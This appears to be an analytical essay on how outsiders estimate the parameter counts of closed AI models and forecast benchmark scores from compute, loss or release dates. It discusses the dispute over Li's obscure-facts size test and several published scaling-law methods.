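Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish also said some of the models under that limit had advanced the frontier, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He acknowledged that publishing the figures would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,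 2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training.

With the same compute, a developer that trains on more text per parameter gets a smaller model, which is cheaper to serve. Mixture-of-experts models also seem to need more text per active parameter than dense ones. Nesov has used ratios of 60 to 240 tokens per active parameter for various mixture-of-experts designs.

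| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters with 10²⁶ FLOP | Active parameters with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 500 billion |
| 60 | 530 billion | 290 billion |
| 120 | 370 billion | 200 billion |
| 240 | 260 billion | 140 billion |

Because this method takes a square root, a compute estimate that is four times too high makes the estimated parameter count only two times too high.

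Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter, which gives about 650 billion active parameters. After McCandlish's statement, he commented on backslashN's post that the number might be about 450 billion. He also lowered the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, at which training a model of that size would take 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comfortably under the compute limit. At 120 tokens per parameter, that limit would have allowed at most 370 billion active parameters.

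A smaller model should also be cheaper to serve, so Nesov had to explain why Opus cost as much as it did. He lowered his assumption about how efficiently the chips run from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. This is reasonable, but the price is then no longer an independent check on the size. With so many adjustable assumptions, an outsider can fit both the price and the compute to quite a wide range of sizes.

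McCandlish said only "most" and didn't list the models. Nesov thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure also includes reinforcement learning, so the pretraining compute, which the formula needs, must be lower by an unknown amount.

The disclosure also makes it harder to forecast the size of the next model, because a forecaster can't assume that a much better model will be much larger. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the recent progress and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

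### Obscure facts

A model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters, however well its developer has trained it to reason. It can work out the answer to a sum, but its parameters have to store facts it can't work out, such as the year a small museum opened. Storing that year takes about 9 bits if the museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025. Li cites experiments in which models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

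Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, turned this idea into a test with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest questions cover facts such as the capital of Portugal, and harder ones cover the founding year of a Taiwanese teachers' university and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. He placed most questions in a tier by checking which of six models, ranging from half a billion parameters to the frontier, could answer them.

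Li then tested 89 open-weight models whose sizes are public and fitted a straight line:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132.

A is the model's average score across the tiers, as a fraction, and N is its total parameter count in billions. The logarithm makes sense because facts get rarer very quickly, so each tenfold increase in size lets a model reach about one further layer of obscurity. To estimate the size of a secret model, Li measured its score and ran the formula backwards:

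N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147).

In the first version of the paper, this put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely on Twitter.

When the fitted line is used to estimate size from a score, small errors in the score become large errors in the size. Each extra percentage point multiplies the estimated size by 1.17, and ten extra points multiply it by 4.8. The largest model in the fit, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so Li also had to assume that the line remains straight for models up to six times that size.

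### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026), reran Li's code and found two serious problems, one of which was faulty questions. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, where several computer scientists shared the name. Greenland was the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. The answer key also had the wrong mountain as the highest in Bangladesh.

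The other, larger problem was the scoring. Li gave a point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models guess wildly on hard questions, so their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although he stated in his paper that it didn't. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, this floor raised the average score of models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, but raised the average for models with over 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57.

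The floor made the scores of large and small models look much closer together than they were. A modest difference in score therefore implied a big difference in size, so the formula gave an enormous estimate for GPT-5.5, which scored well above the open models. Without the floor, a ten-point lead implies a model 2.3 times as large instead of 4.8 times.

After fixing both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. The 90% interval widened to a factor of 5.7 in each direction, which for GPT-5.5 means roughly 0.3 to 8 trillion. They don't believe the 1.5 trillion figure either, and present it as evidence that the method is unreliable.

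Li replied graciously that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted them. He also published the estimates that other scoring rules would have produced, and this table shows some of them. R² is the share of the variation in the open models' scores that the line explains.

| Scoring rule | Models in the fit | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
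|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for wrong answers, with floor (original) | all open models | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| −1 for wrong answers, no floor | all open models | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| −0.5 for wrong answers, no floor | all open models | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| No penalty | all open models | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| No penalty | mixture-of-experts only | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

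(The 9.7 trillion was for GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on, and the 8.8 trillion is for the same model without it.)

Li chose the rule that best fits the open models, but rules that fit almost equally well give very different estimates for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence got an even better fit with a penalty of 0.25 (R² of 0.925), but the resulting sizes for the secret models seemed implausibly low to them. In the table, GPT-5.5 is about 4.5 times as large as Opus 4.7 under one rule and the same size under another.

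Li has since revised the paper to remove the penalty for wrong answers, leave out 89 faulty questions and use 93 open models. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When he removed each open model in turn from the fit and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as the prediction of about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

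Without a penalty, a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer, so cautious models look smaller than they are. This affects the estimates for Anthropic's models most. The revised estimates for Opus models without reasoning are 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Because the later models refuse far more often, Li treats their estimates as lower bounds rather than as evidence that the models shrank. The 236 billion total is barely half of Nesov's guess for Opus 4's active parameters, so both can't be accurate.

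A leaked parameter count of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 allows a rough check of this method. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 0.6 trillion parameters on Li's revised line. The leaked figure is three times that estimate and only just inside its 90% interval.

Despite the dispute, Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed the underlying idea that knowledge of obscure facts grows steadily with the logarithm of size among open models. They also confirmed that newer models don't know more of these facts than older ones of the same size, and they agree that total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do. The test could therefore be a useful complement to estimates from speed and compute. But one commenter on their post expects it to increasingly underestimate sizes, because developers have little commercial reason to teach their models facts such as the founding years of obscure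 museums.

### Measuring part of a model directly

In 2024, researchers used the public interfaces of some closed models to recover their width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Unlike the other methods, this one is a measurement, and it can be exact. But the width alone isn't enough to calculate the parameter count. A dense model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a model with a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion if it has 80 layers and 97 billion if it has 120. For a mixture-of-experts model, an outsider would also need to know the number and size of the experts.

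### Can these estimates settle a forecasting question?

Most existing questions about size require a number from the developer or its staff, so an estimate can't settle them. It can still help a forecaster decide what to bet. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5 with reasoning is 2.0 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can compare it with the prices on Manifold's three questions:

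| Claim about GPT-5 | Probability from Li's estimate | Manifold price |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 trillion parameters | 84% | 87% |
| Fewer than GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion | 44% | 28% |
| More than 100 trillion parameters | practically zero | 15% |

Li's interval reflects the scatter among open models but not the uncertainty about how to score the answers, so the 84% is somewhat too high. The conclusion about 100 trillion is much safer, because no scoring rule Li tried gives an estimate above 11 trillion, even for the stronger GPT-5.5.

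Estimates are much less useful when the competing claims are close together. Li estimates that Grok 4 has 2.0 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. The interval includes both Musk's figure of 3 trillion and the rival figure of 1.7 trillion.

People outside the company can't measure a model's speed or test its knowledge before its release, so training compute is usually the only one of these clues available for a future model. They also have to estimate the compute, and Nesov's guess for Opus 4 was apparently at least three times too high.

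A question's resolution criteria could instead name a particular estimate and its version. The version matters because a question on whether GPT-5.5 has more than 5 trillion parameters would have resolved Yes under Li's first version and No under his revision. A safer rule would be to resolve the question only if the whole 90% interval lies on one side of the threshold. Li's current interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, so a question with a threshold of 1 trillion would resolve Yes and one with a threshold of 20 trillion would resolve No. However, the question's creator would have to annul any question with a threshold inside the interval, and that includes most of the interesting ones.

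## Can a benchmark score be predicted from loss or compute?

A developer who has trained several small models with the same recipe can often predict a larger model's score on a familiar benchmark to within a few percentage points. The prediction is much less accurate if the small models score no better than chance, the task is unusual, or the larger model goes through heavy post-training. Prediction is also harder for outsiders, who rarely know a closed model's compute or loss.

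### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The developer predicts the large model's loss from its compute with a scaling law, then converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, fitted to models that have already taken the test:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

L is the loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, and b + a is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the curve rises as the loss falls. Suppose that for a test with four answers per question b = 0.25, a = 0.70, L₀ = 0.80 and k = 20. Then the curve gives these scores:

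| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | 25.2% |
| 1.00 | 26.3% |
| 0.95 | 28.3% |
| 0.90 | 33.3% |
| 0.80 | 60.0% |
| 0.70 | 86.7% |
| 0.60 | 93.7% |

The second step is harder than the first, partly because small models fall on the flat part of the curve. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically shifts a guessing model's score by about 1.4 points up or down. A developer whose small models have losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.95 can therefore hardly tell whether the curve has begun to rise, let alone where its middle is.

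The steep part of the curve also magnifies any error in the predicted loss. Near the middle, each 0.01 of loss changes the score by 3.5 points. A forecast that misses the loss by 1% would miss the score by about 3 points, even if the developer knew the S-curve perfectly.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for the largest Llama 3 model. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Meta used the loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of the loss on ordinary text. It fitted a straight line between this loss and compute, using small models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. For the S-curve, it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so filled in the upper part of the curve, although their training text and tokenizer were different.

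Training the large model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small model, and Meta found that the forecast was only slightly too low. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation. But GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on the same test, so a forecaster could have guessed without any small models that Meta's large model would score near the maximum. A benchmark in the middle of its S-curve would have been a harder test of the method.

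### Straight from compute to score

A developer can also skip the loss and fit the score directly to compute. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before training had finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how hard the smaller models found them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the other groups went almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

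OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the headline score, which is the average pass rate itself and turned out to be 67.0%. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but converting the average logarithm back into a pass rate gives 30%. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts.

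OpenAI's report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which this kind of forecast would have failed. The model must judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome suggests the opposite. Earlier models did worse on the task as they grew, so a curve fitted to their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the direct method with the two-step one. The team, at Apple, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their direct formula is

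−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the score rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

For example, if Q is 0.20 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.40 at 10²², the formula's −ln Q has fallen by 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92. Another tenfold increase in compute should cut it by 43% again, to 0.52, which makes Q about 0.59. On a test with four answer choices per question, that is a score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.59, or about 69%.

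Krajewski and colleagues fitted both methods to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average. The two-step method missed by 4.4 points when the second step was a straight line and by 4.7 when it was an S-curve. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step amplifies.

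This is good evidence that the direct method works for short extrapolations, but 6.7 times is modest next to Meta's 3,800. The direct fit also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so it provides little evidence about benchmarks that are still too hard for the small models. The errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems). The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the answer key contains wrong answers, as it does in several popular benchmarks, the formula will predict scores that are too high near the top of the range unless the forecaster sets a lower maximum.

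### Averages are easier than single tasks

Outsiders can use published scores instead of training their own models. Lukas Finnveden tried this in 2020 in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which forecast how successors to GPT-3 would perform. He took OpenAI's published scores for eight models of different sizes, including GPT-3, grouped the benchmarks into eleven categories such as translation and reading comprehension, and plotted the scores against loss.

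With loss on the horizontal axis, he could use a scaling law to work out how much compute an efficiently trained model would need for each score. He couldn't simply extend the trend in model size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the smaller ones could use efficiently.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, since he had too few high scores to see where the curves would bend. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, a little pessimistic. Most categories had improved at similar rates. The exceptions included arithmetic and unscrambling letters, where scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose very fast across the larger ones.

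Finnveden (2023) later collected the post and two follow-ups under the same title. In the second follow-up he added Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 was roughly on trend, if a leak about its size and training data was right. For GPT-4, only four of the more than twenty benchmarks had comparable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's score | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | grade-school science | 96.3% | better |
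| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 95.3% | as expected |
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | worse |
| DROP | reading comprehension with arithmetic | 80.9 | worse |

GPT-4's average was on trend even though three of the four individual forecasts missed. Finnveden found the on-trend average slightly disappointing, because GPT-4 also had better algorithms and post-training than the models behind the trend. The result isn't a clean test of the 2020 forecast, because he had since replaced Kaplan's scaling law with Chinchilla's, which predicted faster progress, and he had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

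The average score across many tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task, because some of the errors cancel. If a forecaster typically misses by 15 points on each of 25 tasks, and the errors are independent, the average will be off by about 15/√25 = 3 points. Errors that the tasks share don't cancel, so a forecaster who misjudges the model's compute will get the average wrong too.

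Fitting the curve to more models also helps. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen (2024) found S-curves in scores on two broad benchmarks, and that the errors shrank as more models were added to the fit. The benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the overlap between benchmarks more directly, by compressing the scores of about 100 public models into a few underlying abilities. In their account, model families share these abilities but differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them. A forecaster can therefore include models from different companies in one fit.

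Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, object that Ruan's method fits a separate coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark, which leads to poor predictions. In their own version, a model's ability is

ability = family's starting level + effect of size and training data,

and the effect of size and data is the same for all families. Each benchmark then depends on one or more abilities, such as mathematics or following instructions. If a forecaster knows how one Llama model scored, the formula can give a range for a larger Llama. For an entirely new family, the starting level is unknown until someone has tested at least one member, so the range has to be much wider.

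### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some benchmark scores stay near chance through several generations of models and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

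Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps can come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
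| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but the right-hand column alone shows almost no change and then a sudden jump.

Taking logarithms removes the leap, because the logarithm of the score on a ten-step task is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy on one step. If either logarithm follows a smooth trend, so does the other. This may partly explain why the formulas of OpenAI and Krajewski and colleagues, which use the logarithm of the score, work as well as they do.

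The reply still leaves forecasters with a problem, because a question about a benchmark resolves on the published, all-or-nothing score. A forecaster who has predicted the accuracy on each step has to convert it to that score, which requires knowing how many steps there are and whether mistakes are independent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will score higher than the figures in the table. Some jumps also remain whatever the metric, according to later research cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

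On a multiple-choice test, a larger model can have a lower loss on the correct answer than a smaller model and still get the question wrong. Suppose the smaller model gives a probability of 0.20 to the right answer and 0.15 to the most tempting wrong one, so it picks the right one. The larger model gives 0.30 to the right answer, for a loss of 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it picks the wrong one because it gives that 0.35.

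The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct text, while the score also depends on how much of the remaining probability it gives each of the three wrong answers. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as that of the right one. The wrong answers' probabilities can rise or fall as models grow, and the scaling law for loss doesn't help predict them.

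### How often the trend fails

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a large set of small models in 2024, to see whether scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

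The same task can also look predictable in one project and unpredictable in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two teams had both used, and on three the trends differed between the teams. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, one team's scores followed a clean curve while the other's went up and down. The teams' setups differed in details such as the number of answers per question.

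The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to do better than models trained on the C4 dataset at the same loss on web text. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. OpenAI's losses come only from code, so they could be misleading about other kinds of task.

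The choice of tasks and models probably explains much of why the 39% seems at odds with the small errors that Krajewski and colleagues found on all twelve of their benchmarks. Gadre's largest models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the 46 tasks may have been too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues say one team found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models were too similar in loss. Krajewski and colleagues also found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task.

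So the 39% figure suggests that a forecaster should plot the small models' scores on the particular benchmark before trusting any curve, but it isn't the chance that a forecast for a frontier model will succeed.

### Models with the same loss but different scores

The two-step method assumes that models with the same loss get the same score. This is roughly true of models trained on the same text, but Ge and colleagues show that it can fail for models trained on different text. They trained two series of models on the same sources of web text, code and mathematics, changing only the proportions. At the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. Ge and colleagues also measured the average loss of various open models on benchmark text, and found that models with the same loss scored differently on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU.

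Loss is an imperfect predictor of benchmark scores partly because it is an average over tokens. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.5 to every correct token, while another gives almost 1 to half of them and 0.25 to the rest. Both have a loss of about 0.69, because the second model's loss is close to 0 on the easy half and about 1.39 on the hard half. If the benchmark depends mostly on the tokens that the second model finds hard, the first model will do better despite having the same loss.

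Ge and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. They trained a small scoring program to choose the weights, using 550 examples and more than 50 open models. The predicted scores had a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict a model's benchmark scores instead of using a fixed formula. Its inputs are the model's scores so far in the training run and the probability that model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens. They trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then tested it on other runs, using the first 20% of each run to predict the scores for the rest.

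Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 points for the ordinary S-curve. This was despite Hu and colleagues giving the S-curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu also worked on models unlike those it had trained on, including ones with up to 12 billion parameters, whereas the S-curve's errors were about four times as large on these as on familiar models.

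The network predicts a range as well as a single score. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, so they were slightly too narrow. When Hu and colleagues used it to pick the better of two training set-ups, it was right 76.6% of the time.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the model's earlier scores rather than from the token probabilities. On MMLU, the S-curve missed by 3.57 points, a version of the network given no losses missed by 2.11, and the full network missed by 2.02. The network is useful to a developer who has already begun a run and wants to know whether to continue. It is less useful before training starts, when there are no earlier scores, and it doesn't help outsiders, because the leading companies don't publish scores from unfinished runs.

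### Benchmarks on which small models score zero

The benchmarks people most want to forecast are often the hardest ones, on which small models score at or near zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, but the models trained with less than a tenth of its compute all scored between 0.5% and 2%. To forecast the large model's accuracy, Marin had to fit the relationship between loss and score on other developers' models, much as Meta had used Llama 2.

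*Hinted Scaling Laws*, published by a Stanford team in November 2026, proposes making the test easier until the small models start to succeed. The team gives each model part of a worked solution, varies how much it reveals, and fits the score to compute and help together. They tried three kinds of hint:

- showing the beginning of a solution and leaving the model to finish it;
- showing the whole solution with some of its words hidden;
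- letting a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence the choice of each token.

Revealing more of the solution raised scores smoothly, much as more compute did. With half the words of the solution visible, even Delphi models trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

The method works because a forecaster can learn how much compute a hint is worth. Here is a simplified version of the formula, with made-up numbers:

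score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2 × (log₁₀ C − 24) + 6H.

H is the amount of help, from 0 for none to 1 for a full hint. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to z and a full hint adds 6, so a full hint raises z as much as a thousandfold increase in compute.

| Compute | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 12% | 73% | 98% |

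A developer with only the two smaller models could learn almost nothing from the first column. But the developer can use the other columns to estimate how fast scores rise with compute and with help, and then calculate that the large model will score 12% with no hint. The real formula also has a floor and a ceiling, which the team fits to the data.

On Delphi, the team used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOP. The best version, which used hints from the stronger model, came within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

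The team also tested models after post-training, on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all the model families and benchmarks, including Delphi on GSM8K, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The most extreme case was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on AIME, where an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

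These results are very good, but all of them are backtests. The team also chose the cases where hints should help most, leaving out families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. The forecasts need several training runs of each small model. When the team used only one run at each level of compute, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The forecasts also need a correct worked solution to every problem, which will be harder to get as benchmarks move towards problems that no person has solved.

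### What post-training and the test set-up change

Nearly all these formulas describe base models, so they leave out the effect of post-training, which can be very large. GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, so no curve from loss to score could have predicted how much higher o3 would score.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute after others have post-trained the model as well as they can. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of open models, including more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models fall below. They then checked whether a curve fitted to the models from one period still held for those from the next, across four periods ending in March 2025.

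| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% | less well in the earliest comparison |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 53.9% | no, newer models beat it too often |
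| MuSR | reasoning over long texts | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA | expert-level science | 42.4% | yes |

On the four benchmarks marked "yes", the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A curve that was 20 points too high would also pass this test, because the share can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a second measure, which penalises a curve that is too far from the scores in either direction. This measure was stable on the same four benchmarks. Compute improved the forecasts less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the S-curve differed from 98% by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

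They also tested new models only within the range of compute the older models covered. Their results therefore show that scores at a given compute can stay stable from one period to the next, but not that the curve extends to a much larger model.

Mathematics was the main exception because developers kept finding better ways to train models on it. Base models already score close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro, so post-training can add little there, but they score far below the limit on competition mathematics and instruction following. A compute curve is therefore more reliable for tests of knowledge than for tests of reasoning, where its forecasts are likely to be too low when post-training is improving.

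Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, varied the number of solved examples in the prompt from none to 511. The first few examples helped a lot and later ones much less. Their formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for prompt length, so a forecaster has to specify both.

Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of two Llama 2 models and then applied it to five other models. Its predictions for the larger Llama 2 70B were within about 3 points on all three kinds of task. For Google's small Gemma 2 2B, its prediction was 26 points too low on common-sense questions, so a formula that works within one model family can fail badly on another.

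The number of attempts matters in a similar way. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a programming problem and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts on HumanEval. Its predictions for larger models and more attempts than those in the fit were off by 2.8 points on average. They also found that models with more training compute gained more from extra attempts. A curve fitted to single-attempt scores will therefore give too low a forecast for a launch chart that shows the best of several attempts, and the size of the error will depend on the model.

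## Can scores be extrapolated from the calendar alone?

Scores can often be extrapolated from the calendar alone, at least for a few months ahead. Without knowing a model's compute or loss, an outsider can plot the best scores so far against the models' release dates and extend the trend to the date of the next model. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, algorithms and post-training. The forecast therefore holds only while the combined pace of these improvements stays the same, and that pace has changed at least once since 2023.

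### Fitting a trend to one benchmark

The forecaster first drops every model that didn't set a record, because weak models come out all the time and would lower the trend. Then they fit a straight line or an S-curve to the rest. Suppose the record on a benchmark was 40% in January 2026 and 60% in July. A straight line adds 20 points every six months. An S-curve multiplies the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by the same factor, here 2.25, every six months.

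| Date | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 80% | 77% |
| July 2027 | 100% | 88% |
| January 2028 | 120% | 94% |

The straight line and the S-curve hardly differ for the first half-year, but then the line runs past 100%. The S-curve stays below 100%, but there is little left to forecast once the best models get nearly everything right. Developers then move to a harder benchmark, and its scores don't continue the old curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can extrapolate scores for models several years away, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

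### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the published scores. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers:

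expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same formula to individual questions to build a separate index for mathematics. With a = 0.1 and made-up difficulties, two benchmarks might give these scores:

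| Model's ability | Old benchmark (difficulty 130) | New benchmark (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 27% | 3% |
| 140 | 73% | 18% |
| 165 | 97% | 73% |

The old benchmark separates the first two models well, and the new one separates the last two. Because the middle model was tested on both, Epoch AI can compare the first model with the last even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

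The ECI sets its arbitrary zero and unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts, so a straight line on an ECI chart means the odds grow at a constant percentage rate.

### An ECI forecast for November 2026

GPT-5 makes a convenient starting point, since its score of 150 is fixed by definition. It came out in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed 1.26 years later, on 9 November 2026. At 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since late 2024, the forecast for that day is

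150 + 14 × 1.26 = 167.6.

The 11 November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a record score of 174. The forecast was therefore 6.4 points too low, and the model reached that score about five and a half months ahead of the trend.

The choice of slope accounts for much of the error:

| Slope | Points a year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate before April 2024 | 8 | 160.1 | −13.9 |
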